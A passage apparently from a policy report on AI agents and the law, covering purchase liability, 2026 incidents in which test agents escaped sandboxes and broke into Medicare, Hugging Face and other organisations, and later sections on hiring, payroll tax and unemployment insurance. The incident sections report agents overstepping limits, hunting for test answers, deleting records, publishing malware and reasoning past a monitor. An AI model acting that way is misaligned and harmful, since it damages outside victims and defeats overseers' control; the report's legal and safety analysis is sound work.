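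That is fair enough when she chose the boots and the agent only placed the order. It becomes less fair as she decides less, for example if she asks for "good boots for the Alps" or tells the agent to keep the whole family in shoes for a year. The commentary to the 1999 act allows that programs might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and leaves courts to interpret the definition accordingly, but it doesn't specify who should pay.

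The Singapore court's method also works less well here. The court could ask what the programmer had in mind because the trading program was deterministic, meaning that it always gave the same output for the same input. The programmer had written the extreme price into it himself, as a fallback for when market data ran out. With an agent built on a language model, neither Maria nor the supplier's engineers had any view about size 41 for a court to find.

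Wu proposes replacing the Ninth Circuit's test with one that doesn't depend on where the computer is. Courts would ask whom the agent was acting for. An agent following its user's directions would have the user's right to enter a site, unless the site could show that the company behind the agent had used the visit for its own purposes. This would be an improvement, because Comet and ChatGPT's agent would get the same answer.

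It works best for narrow errands. Suppose the agent that keeps Maria's family in shoes belongs to a company that earns a commission from one retailer, and the agent keeps choosing that retailer. Each purchase serves both Maria and the company. The shop can't see her instructions, as Wu concedes, and would have to get them through a lawsuit. Maria can see them, but they are so broad that almost any pair of shoes would satisfy them. Acts that no user asked for, which the next section covers, are harder still because there is no errand to examine.

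For purchases, limits that people set in advance will probably matter more than either test. A $100 cap would have stopped the order for 39 pairs at the payment stage, and requiring the agent to ask before buying anything non-refundable would prevent many losses that a return can't fix. But suppliers decide whether agents offer such settings and what the defaults are, and a supplier has less reason to make the defaults strict if the user pays for mistakes.

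## Break-ins by AI agents in 2026 and the search for a responsible person

In 2026, while AI companies were training and testing agents, some of the agents broke into outside organisations' computers as they tried to finish their tasks. Nobody asked for these break-ins, whereas an agent that buys the wrong item was at least asked to buy something. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one case as involving "dangerous actions that no human directed". A prosecutor or a victim who goes to court normally has to identify a person or company at fault, which is difficult in these cases.

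### The Medicare portal

Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, manages data on more than 27 million people, according to VicNews' *An OpenAI agent hacked Medicare. Will anyone be held responsible?* (2026). Before dawn on 19 June 2026, an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending tried and failed to get unpublished data from a government health institute. It then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another agency, Services Australia, and retrieved public and non-public data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

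The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the model had reached patient records or personal information, or deleted anything. But OpenAI was slow to report the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces the delay through almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing past training and evaluation runs. OpenAI didn't email Services Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after the team had documented it. The email went to an address for tips from the public, and staff there didn't look at it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email.

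Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 23 September and called it "obviously unacceptable" (Smalley and Greig, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, 2026). OpenAI apologised five days later. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company accepted that it should have responded better.

### Hugging Face and Anthropic's tests

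OpenAI's agents had done more damage at Hugging Face. In July several models were taking a test of hacking skill in an environment that OpenAI meant to keep off the internet. They got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. Of the test tasks the agents discussed with one another, 93% came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Most of the agents already had the correct answer but believed the grading software would also check how they had found it. It didn't, so the extra days of intrusion added nothing to their scores. Hugging Face detected the break-in and announced it on 16 July, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had carried it out.

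The disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had broken into three organisations. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

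All four incidents happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. Each model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target and deleted records there. An internal research model broke into outside systems but stopped when it concluded they were real. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then used a login leaked from one of them to enter a security firm's database. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

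### Intent

Under Australia's Criminal Code, a person who causes unauthorised access to restricted data commits an offence if they intend the access and know that it is unauthorised. The maximum penalty is two years in prison, and the offence can cover conduct abroad that takes effect in Australia.

Prosecutors can't charge the agent, because bots have no legal personality and can't go to jail (Patrick 2026, *Criminal bots. When AI goes rogue, who goes to jail?*). Whoever set the task had asked for research on medical spending, which is not a crime. The remaining candidate for prosecution is OpenAI as a company.

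The Criminal Code has an unusually wide rule for attributing intent to companies. It applies if a company's board or a senior manager authorised or permitted the offence, and also if the company's culture encouraged, tolerated or led to it. Prosecutors would probably rely on the model's weak safeguards. According to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026), OpenAI said that the breach came from an internal model without the safeguards on its public products. But a company can supervise a model badly without intending or tolerating break-ins. The drafters also had employees in mind, whose intentions a court can examine. Prosecutors could charge OpenAI, but a conviction looks unlikely.

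With many products, a prosecutor could also look at the deployer, the organisation that puts a developer's model into use. A hospital that had set the agent the same task would have faced questions. In the Medicare case, OpenAI was both developer and deployer.

American prosecutors face much the same difficulty. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that some legal experts think a criminal investigation would face an extremely high burden, because the agents acted autonomously and there is no evidence that the companies designed them to hack anyone. The "tool" ruling that helped Perplexity would help OpenAI less, since the Hugging Face agents were running on OpenAI's own systems, not on a customer's computer. OpenAI could still say that it never intended the access.

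Some agents' logs contain written evidence of something like guilty knowledge. During the Hugging Face break-in, one agent wrote in its reasoning log, "This is arguably unauthorized." Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its software on the real internet would be "NOT okay". Notes like these on a human hacker's laptop would be strong evidence for a conviction. But the logs don't show that any employee knew, and they may not reliably show what the model knew.

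In July Anthropic accepted Mythos 5's stated belief that it was in a simulation, and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Its researchers then re-ran the model from various points in the transcript, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when shown the same outputs without the earlier context. In September Anthropic withdrew its July explanation and described the behaviour as biased reasoning and recklessness.

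"Recklessness" here means the model's tendency to pursue a task even when doing so could cause harm. That tendency doesn't make Anthropic legally reckless. To prove legal recklessness, a prosecutor would have to show that the company knew of a substantial risk and took it without justification.

### Foreseeable harm

Negligence does not require intent. To sue OpenAI, Services Australia would have to show that the company owed it a duty of care, that the risk was foreseeable, that a reasonable developer would have taken precautions against it, and that a loss followed.

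OpenAI could argue that nothing like this had happened before. Neither it nor Anthropic had disclosed a comparable incident by June, and eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026) describes the July escape as a scenario the developers had not anticipated. But a claimant needs to show only that this general kind of harm was foreseeable. In late May an OpenAI team had already seen an agent reach the internet when it was not supposed to, although the leaders who handled a security incident in July didn't grasp how serious this was. OpenAI also accepts in its account that AI systems have cheated at their tasks for at least a decade. The evidence of foreseeability is arguable for June, since an agent that gets online has not necessarily hacked anyone, but it is much stronger for any later case. After the July disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler told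 clients that the risk was "no longer hypothetical".

Loss is probably the bigger obstacle for Services Australia. Its losses would be mostly staff time and repairs, and courts are cautious about awarding damages for purely financial loss in negligence. The agency could easily spend more on a lawsuit than it recovered.

The company whose records Opus 4.7 deleted has a better claim, but both Anthropic and Irregular, the partner that built the exercises, are possible defendants because both failed to notice the open connection. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is a sensible attitude for engineers but not an admission of liability.

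### What governments have done so far

Albanese said that an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could be criminally charged, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). On 6 October, Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney about new measures to prevent a repeat, according to Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Some experts support charges, according to the headline of Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026). The government has set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review by its agencies. It also has a stronger case for the AI safety law it wants to introduce in 2027.

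*AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reported on 13 October that California's attorney general had begun an inquiry but that no US prosecutor had filed criminal charges. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the federal hacking statute to "AI agent operators".

If such a law still required prosecutors to prove that the operator intended the access, OpenAI would be almost as hard to convict as it is now. If it didn't, someone who asked an agent to find a cheap flight could become a criminal because the agent entered the wrong system. Requiring proof of recklessness would be a reasonable compromise, since it would cover a company that knew its agents broke out of tests and carried on anyway.

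OpenAI promised money for Australian cyber defences and a local response task force. This may be worth more to Australia than damages would have been, but OpenAI made the offer without a court deciding what it owed.

### Strict liability or protection for developers

Under strict liability, a developer would pay for harm its agents caused, however careful it had been. Tucker quotes Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, who compares developers, with some hesitation, to someone who owns a tiger and leaves the cage unlocked. The owner in that comparison is negligent, but American courts have traditionally held tiger owners liable for the harm their animals cause even if the cage was securely locked.

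Workers' compensation freed injured workers from having to prove that their employer was at fault. The best argument for doing the same for victims of AI agents is that the developer has nearly all the evidence. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, and Anthropic needed two searches to find its four incidents. An outside victim who had to prove what the developer should have done differently would start with almost no evidence.

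Strict liability would do little when an incident causes minor damage but points to a serious risk, as in the Medicare case. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes allowing punitive damages in such cases, even where no human acted maliciously or recklessly, so that developers pay for the disaster they risked as well as the minor harm they caused. Courts would have to estimate the cost of a disaster that didn't happen, and two judges could reach very different figures.

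A more practical objection is that strict liability penalises companies that look for intrusions. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's July report had not noticed the intrusion when Anthropic contacted them. If a company has to pay for each intrusion it finds, it has less reason to search its records.

This is the case for easing liability for developers that search and report. American aviation has a similar policy, under which pilots who report their own accidental rule-breaking within ten days usually escape a penalty. Any protection for AI companies should depend on how quickly they report. Anthropic notified the three organisations, or began trying to reach them, three days after it found the incidents. OpenAI told Hugging Face within about a day of making the connection, but took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia. Blanket protection would treat all three responses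 alike. Waiving penalties for prompt reports but still making companies compensate their victims would keep most of the incentive to search. A later section covers the liability clauses in some pending American bills.

### Duties for the agents themselves

None of these remedies imposes legal duties on the agent itself. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that legislators should do so without giving agents any rights. Developers would have to build agents that refuse to break a core set of laws, whoever gives the order. O'Keefe and colleagues worry most about what they call AI henchmen, agents that would commit crimes for a boss or a government when a human subordinate might refuse or tell the police.

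This proposal would simplify the Medicare case. A court could ask whether the agent did something that would be an offence if a human had done it, without having to find an employee who intended it. Kolt (2026) notes in *Superintelligence and Law* that the frontier AI laws of California and New York already refer to conduct by models that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if committed by a human". In California's law, though, the phrase helps define catastrophic risk, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, far more harm than the Medicare breach caused.

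Kolt argues that agents will become subjects of law in practice, whatever their formal status, because their actions will either comply with the law or break it. But nobody can fine or imprison a model, so a duty on the agent has to work through its developer, for example by keeping the agent off the market until tests show that it obeys the law.

Anthropic's experiments give some reason to think such training could work. When researchers added clues that an attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead with it much less often. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

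The same work also shows how a law-following agent could fail. Mythos 5 applied roughly the right rule, that the attack would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that the internut was fake. Its reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which would have missed the incident. An agent can obey the law only if it is right about the facts, so training in legal rules would have to come with training against convenient conclusions. A 30% failure rate is also still very high when the failure is a crime.

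### Legal personhood

The most radical answer is to make the agent a legal person, as a company is. It could then own money, carry insurance and be sued. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons". More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, and some warned that manufacturers would use it to escape responsibility.

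A strong objection to making AI agents legal persons is that developers could use them to avoid liability, because an agent has only the money that somebody gives it. A developer could put $10,000 into an agent's account and leave the victims of a $10 million accident to sue the agent. Air Canada tried a crude form of this argument when it denied responsibility for what its chatbot had said. Required insurance would help, but legislators could require developers to carry it without making agents legal persons. It is also unclear what the legal person would be. The Hugging Face break-in involved many copies of more than one model, which worked together and adopted one another's goals. An agent ID could label each copy, but a court would still have to decide which of them could be sued.

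Several American states have denied AI legal personhood. Idaho did so in 2022 with a law that also covers animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and in 2024 Utah barred its government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI. These laws stop a company from arguing in state courts that its agent is a separate person who should take the blame, but they don't establish who should take it instead.

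Bans on legal personhood for AI may also do less than their sponsors hoped. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that American law already lets people set up a limited liability company and hand control of it to software. The company would be the legal person, so a ban might not affect it. But the bans don't rule out duties like those in *Law-Following AI*, which don't require personhood. A legislature would have to write those duties separately, since an offence that begins with the words "a person who" would not cover an agent.

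## Hiring, payroll taxes and unemployment insurance

An AI agent can't earn a taxable wage, so when it takes over a job, the government loses the tax on the worker's wage. AI was already affecting hiring before agents could replace workers, because applicants were using it to write to employers.

### What a tailored application showed

An employer can't see directly how good each applicant is. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how applicants can reveal their ability by doing something that is harder for weaker applicants. Suppose a strong programmer can tailor a letter to a particular job in ten minutes, because she understands the task at once, while a weak programmer needs an hour. If a better chance of getting the job is worth half an hour of work to each of them, the strong programmer will write the letter and the weak one will send a standard text. The employer can then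 tell them apart, even if the letters contain no useful facts. Once a chatbot can write the letter in seconds, both programmers send one and the employer learns nothing from it.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a short written proposal and a price. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and the 2.7 million applications for them. They measured effort as the time between a freelancer opening a job post and applying, using the platform's internal records. To measure tailoring, they had a language model score each proposal on nine questions, such as whether the writer had read the details of the job and understood its goal. A proposal almost identical to another from the same freelancer got no credit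 for tailoring.

On Freelancer.com before ChatGPT's release, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher on tailoring to the job improved a freelancer's chances as much as cutting the price by $26, when the average bid was about $149. Freelancers who made more effort tended to score higher and were more likely to complete the job. After the release, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and the score no longer predicted who would finish. The site added its own AI writing tool in April 2023, and among proposals written with it, those that took less time tended to score higher.

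Galdin and Silbert then estimated who loses when proposals stop being informative. They used the data from before ChatGPT to estimate each freelancer's ability and costs, and simulated the same market without proposals, so that employers saw only prices, ratings and work histories. In the simulation, employers hired freelancers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Ratings and other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the differences in ability, so they were a poor substitute for proposals. More able freelancers also tended to charge more, which hurt them once price mattered more. Average wages fell by 5%, but employers were about as well off as before, because lower prices made up for weaker work.

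In the simulation, nothing can replace the proposals. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same platform and found that employers began to give more weight to a freelancer's past work on it. They found no evidence that overall hiring rates or wages had changed, though they followed the market for only six months after the AI tool arrived. In Galdin and Silbert's own records, employers filled jobs 97% as often after ChatGPT as before, and freelancers completed them 99% as often. The 19% is therefore a better estimate of what proposals used to be worth to able freelancers than of how those freelancers have fared since.

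Judging applicants by past work puts newcomers at a disadvantage because they have none to show. After ChatGPT's release, 84% of the freelancers applying for these jobs had never won one on the platform, up from 71%.

Two other studies suggest that the effect depends on how recruiters read applications. *Labor market signals*, a paper accepted by the *Journal of Labor Economics*, found that language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interviews. The improvements were mostly in the standard parts of the letter, which recruiters didn't weigh heavily. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they placed more value on good letters written by people, though they can act on this only if they can tell which letters those are. The economist Bo Cowgill argues in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* that AI can make applicants harder to tell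 apart under some conditions and easier under others. It might make them easier to tell apart if, for example, the people who are best at a job are also best at using AI to describe their abilities.

### More applications and more interviews

Jobs in Galdin and Silbert's sample attracted an average of 29 applications each before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards. Employers on the platform they studied receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, Galdin says in the Tuck School of Business article *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* Knowledge at Wharton's *AI Is Killing the Cover Letter* reports that firms in the wider job market sometimes sort through 250 or more candidates. The New York Times reported in June 2025 that people were submitting 11,000 applications a minute through LinkedIn, up over 45% from a year earlier.

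An increase in job applications leads to further increases. When twice as many people apply for the same number of jobs, each application is half as likely to succeed, so applicants have to send twice as many to keep the same chance of being hired. On Freelancer.com, the success rate per application fell to 45% of its earlier level.

Screening applications with software won't restore the information they used to contain. Galdin and Silbert's score, which is much like what an automated screening tool might produce, stopped predicting who would finish the job. Employers can instead ask for something that still takes effort, such as a supervised test or an in-person interview. In June 2025 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company would bring back at least one round of in-person interviews. Meeting applicants also helps employers catch those using false identities. But requiring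 people to appear in person shuts some of them out, as it does in public consultations.

### Replacing a salary with a subscription

Suppose an American firm pays an employee $100,000 a year and then replaces her with an AI agent that costs $20,000. She and the firm each paid 7.65% of her salary in payroll taxes, so the government loses $15,300 a year. Of that, $12,400 went to Social Security, which pays pensions and disability benefits, and $2,900 went to the hospital fund of Medicare, the public health insurance for people over 65. She also stops paying income tax on the salary, which would have been about $13,170 in 2026 if she was single and took the standard deduction.

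The firm had been spending $107,650 on her, including its half of the payroll taxes. Its profit therefore rises by $87,650, and corporate tax at 21% takes about $18,400 of that. The federal government ends up with about $10,000 less a year.

The result changes if she finds another job. The table compares the federal taxes in each case, assuming a new job pays $70,000.

| Federal tax per year | She keeps her job | Agent replaces her, no new job | Agent replaces her, new job at $70,000 |
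|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll taxes | $15,300 | $0 | $10,710 |
| Her income tax | $13,170 | $0 | $6,570 |
| Corporate tax on the extra profit | $0 | $18,407 | $18,407 |
| Total | $28,470 | $18,407 | $35,687 |

If she finds the new job, total revenue rises by about $7,200, because the government taxes both the firm's extra profit and her new wage. But Social Security and Medicare's hospital fund still lose $4,590 between them. The corporate tax goes instead to the Treasury's general fund, which pays for most other federal spending. Medicare's other fund, which covers doctors' bills and prescriptions, does draw on general revenue, but her payroll taxes never went into it.

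Congress can replace lost payroll tax revenue with general revenue, as it did in 2011 and 2012 when it cut the payroll tax by two percentage points. If it doesn't act, the law limits Social Security benefits to what the program can pay from its own income and reserves. Forecasters already expected the retirement reserves to run out in the early 2030s, without accounting for AI, so pensioners would bear part of the loss when payroll tax revenue falls.

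The example assumes that the agent does the same work, the firm makes enough profit to pay the full corporate rate, and the firm doesn't cut its prices. If competitors forced the firm to pass on the whole saving, there would be no extra profit to tax. Customers would have $87,650 more to spend, but the United States has no general federal tax on spending. The example also leaves out state taxes, the AI company's tax on its $20,000, and tax on dividends. If the firm paid out all its extra profit to shareholders who owed 15% on it, they would pay about $10,400, which would close the gap in total revenue. But retirement accounts, charities and foreign investors hold much of the American stock market, and they pay little or no US tax on dividends.

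### Taxing something other than wages

Payroll taxes bring in about a third of US federal revenue, and individual income tax, which people pay mostly on wages, brings in about half. About three quarters of federal revenue depends on employment. The share in Britain is lower, at a little over 42%, partly because Britain also has a large value added tax.

Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026) considers what governments should tax if machines become able to do nearly all economically valuable work. It recommends shifting taxes from labour towards consumption while people still do most of the consuming. In the example above, a consumption tax would raise money when the firm's owners spent their extra profit, or when its customers spent their savings from lower prices.

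Korinek and Lockwood would not put a special tax on the $20,000 subscription. *The future of tax policy* (2026) distinguishes AI services that people buy for their own use from AI that firms invest in to produce something else. A tax on a chatbot that someone uses at home for fun is an ordinary consumption tax. A tax on the computing power that an engineering firm uses to design bridges makes bridges more expensive, and they compare it to taxing steel during the industrial revolution.

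Korinek and Lockwood would also tax income from owning something in fixed supply, such as undeveloped land, rights to radio frequencies or a unique dataset. The argument is strongest for land, since taxing it doesn't reduce its supply. But a company that expects a heavy tax on an existing dataset has less reason to collect another.

For the more distant future, Korinek and Lockwood propose taxing autonomous AI systems themselves. If such systems eventually produced most of the economy's value and also used up a growing share of its resources, people's spending would be too small a part of the economy to tax. Korinek and Lockwood treat the choice of rate as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to take from a lake. Suppose the AI systems own $100 billion of capital that grows by 10% a year. An annual tax of 8% of the capital raises $8 billion in the first year but leaves growth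 of only 2%. A tax of 2% raises $2 billion and leaves growth of 8%, so its annual revenue catches up after about 24 years. The right rate therefore depends on how much people today care about income that far ahead.

This framework is for an economy that doesn't exist yet, and even its near-term part is open to objections. Poorer households spend a larger share of their income than richer ones, so a consumption tax takes a larger share of it unless the government returns some of the money. Taxes on wages may also last longer than the framework suggests. If labour's share of national income fell from 60% to 40% while the economy grew by 60%, total wages would still rise, from 60 to 64 for every 100 of the original income. Wage taxes would then bring in more than before, though the cost of pensions and health care might grow faster. A new consumption tax would do no more for Social Security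 than corporate tax does unless Congress directed the money there.

### Unemployment insurance and people who were never employed

American unemployment insurance typically replaces about half of a lost wage, up to a limit, for up to 26 weeks in most states. It dates from 1935, and employers pay for it through payroll taxes. To qualify, a person must have lost a job through no fault of their own, be looking for another, and have earned enough in a "base period", usually the first four of the last five complete calendar quarters.

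If an agent replaces the employee in the tax example, she can claim unemployment benefits. A 23-year-old who graduated in May and has sent out 300 applications can't, because she has no wages to insure. Freelancers like those on Freelancer.com mostly can't either, since nobody pays the insurance tax on their earnings. The designers of unemployment insurance assumed that the risk to workers was losing a job, as when a factory closes, so the program doesn't help people who can't get hired because firms keep their staff but stop recruiting.

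Unemployment insurance taxes give firms a small incentive to hire less rather than lay off workers. A state usually charges an employer a higher rate after its former workers claim benefits, but the firm pays nothing extra for a graduate it never hired. Like injured workers before workers' compensation, graduates who aren't hired bear the loss and have little influence over the rule.

Some unemployment programs have covered people with little or no work history. In Denmark, a graduate who joins an unemployment fund within two weeks of finishing a course can draw benefits at a reduced rate without having worked. In 2020, Congress created a temporary program that covered some people without enough work history, including those whose new job had fallen through because of the pandemic. It ended in September 2021. The main argument against a permanent version is that officials can check a lost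 job against the employer's records, but would have to take a new graduate's word that she was looking for work. Denmark handles this by setting a deadline, paying a reduced rate and expecting members to report on their job search.

### The evidence on jobs in 2026

Whether this gap in coverage matters depends on how much AI is reducing hiring. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records from ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% after November 2022, and by 4% even in the most exposed fifth, so there was no sign of widespread job losses.

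Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had also grown by 10% (89 instead of 110, from a starting level of 100), and this is the figure most news reports quote. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The gap arose because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, not because they dismissed them any faster than before. The falls were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them rather than to help them with it.

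Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the gap but don't claim to prove that AI caused it. When they compared occupations that employ similar shares of graduates, the gap between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI fell from about 18 percentage points to 9. That could be because employers are cutting graduate jobs for unrelated reasons, or because AI is replacing the kind of knowledge that universities teach. The gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP records.

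The strongest evidence against AI as the cause is the timing. Iscenko and Millet (2026) found that job advertisements in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release. They argue that employment fell later because firms had slowed hiring and were no longer replacing people who left. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that exposed occupations were on a different path during the pandemic, but say the difference had returned to about its earlier level by November 2022. A slowdown in 2022 explains a gap in 2023 well, but it does not easily explain why the gap was still growing in 2026, long after interest rates peaked.

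Remote work is a harder alternative explanation to rule out. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler studied 243 million hires in four English-speaking countries between 2017 and 2025. They found that the AI effect on junior hiring largely disappeared once they accounted for working from home, according to HCAMag's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs*. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work to the ADP records, the gap narrowed only from about 18 points to 15. The results may differ because Lambert and Schindler counted new hires up to 2025, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted people in work up to mid-2026. Jobs exposed to AI are also hard to distinguish from jobs that can be done remotely. The more a job can be done remotely, the easier it is to automate, according to Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont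 les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026).

France has a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, a Banque de France post from October 2026 by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that since late 2022 permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI. Contract terminations were also falling, and total employment at firms that used AI heavily did not differ significantly from that at other firms. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the effect at 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), however, concluded that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect because firms' use of it is still modest and recent.

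Canadian studies have found little sign that AI has reduced hiring. In *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, a Statistics Canada study, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. They could not tell whether recent trends reflected AI, the aftermath of the pandemic, population changes or trade tensions with the United States. A later study by the agency found little evidence that AI was to blame for the decline in youth hiring, MoneySense reported in *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

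Canada's youth unemployment is worst among 15- to 19-year-olds, whose rate had climbed above 20% by mid-2026, and few teenagers would have been heading for the office jobs that AI affects most. But the Canadian rise, like the American gap, came mainly from slower hiring. CSLS's *Weak Hiring, Not Layoffs, Behind Canada’s Youth Unemployment Surge* (2026) attributes 89.3% of the increase in Canadian unemployment since early 2023 to people finding jobs more slowly. The Bank of Canada similarly found that in the occupations most exposed to AI, the risk of unemployment has risen since 2019 mainly because it is harder to get hired.

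### How urgent reform is

These figures suggest at most a small loss of payroll tax. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them had jobs exposed to AI in 2022. Even if AI caused the whole 19% shortfall, the missing jobs would be about 1% of jobs in the sample, and a smaller share of wages because young people earn less. Some of those young people will also have found other work and be paying tax on it.

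It makes sense to prepare a tax reform now but not to rush it into law, because a consumption tax would take years to design and introduce, and nobody knows yet whether AI will shrink the total wage bill. Moving general revenue into Social Security would be much quicker, and Congress will soon have to consider it anyway because the pension fund already faces a shortfall.

The case for changing unemployment insurance is stronger, and it doesn't depend on whether AI caused the weak hiring. A graduate who can't find a first job has no income whether employers stopped hiring because of chatbots, remote work or interest rates. In both North American countries, the problem is weak hiring, but the insurance covers only layoffs.

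Economists treat new claims for unemployment benefits as an early warning of trouble in the job market, but people who have never had a job can't file them, so claims can stay low while young people's prospects get worse. Hiring rates by age and occupation would give a better warning. American employers already report each worker's wages to the state every quarter, but most states don't ask for the worker's occupation.

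## Rival views of how long the transition will last

Researchers' estimates of how fast AI will change work range from a few years to several decades, and how urgently a country needs new taxes or a new kind of unemployment insurance depends on that speed. They disagree partly because they are timing different things. Capability is what the best AI systems can do, adoption is how much people and organisations use them, and legal change is how quickly legislatures, courts and agencies rewrite the rules.

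AI capability, the use of AI, and adaptation to it can move at very different speeds in the same institution. Chatbots could draft a passable lawsuit by the end of 2022, but the self-represented share of federal plaintiffs took almost three years to double, and Congress last added federal judges on a large scale in 1990.

The transition lasts until the rules are no longer written as if only humans act, so legal change determines when it ends. Faster progress in AI can start the transition sooner or make it more harmful, but someone still has to change the rules to end it.

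### Adoption over decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that a better model has little effect until someone builds a product with it and organisations rearrange their work around that product. Factory owners gained little from electric power for almost forty years after Edison's first generating station. The gains came when they redesigned whole factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

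Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor draw on a list of about 50 systems that predict people's outcomes or behavior, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most use decades-old statistical techniques. One hospital tool for spotting sepsis looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. Its inputs had included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already begun to treat.

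Usage figures fit this view fairly well. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that this came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI was assisting with 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025. Hours and tasks are different measures, so the two figures don't give a growth rate, but the later one means that more than nine tenths of work tasks were still done without AI. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, calls AI a "rounding error" in everyday life and thinks the full change could take a century, though this is one researcher's impression.

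Slow adoption of AI inside organisations is the weakest part of the case that institutions have decades to adapt, at least for courts and public agencies, because many of the people straining them are outside. A patient can use AI to write a hospital a seven-page complaint without anyone's approval, while the hospital may need a regulator's approval to use an AI diagnostic tool. Some German social courts blame chatbots for most of their extra cases, even though little chatbot use concerns official business. A small share of a very large number of users is enough to overwhelm an office that expected most people not to write.

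Narayanan has since qualified the 2025 essay's claim that impacts would be slow even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. In July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, he said that the framework was right "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AI systems that improve themselves. But he also said that no achievement in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work.

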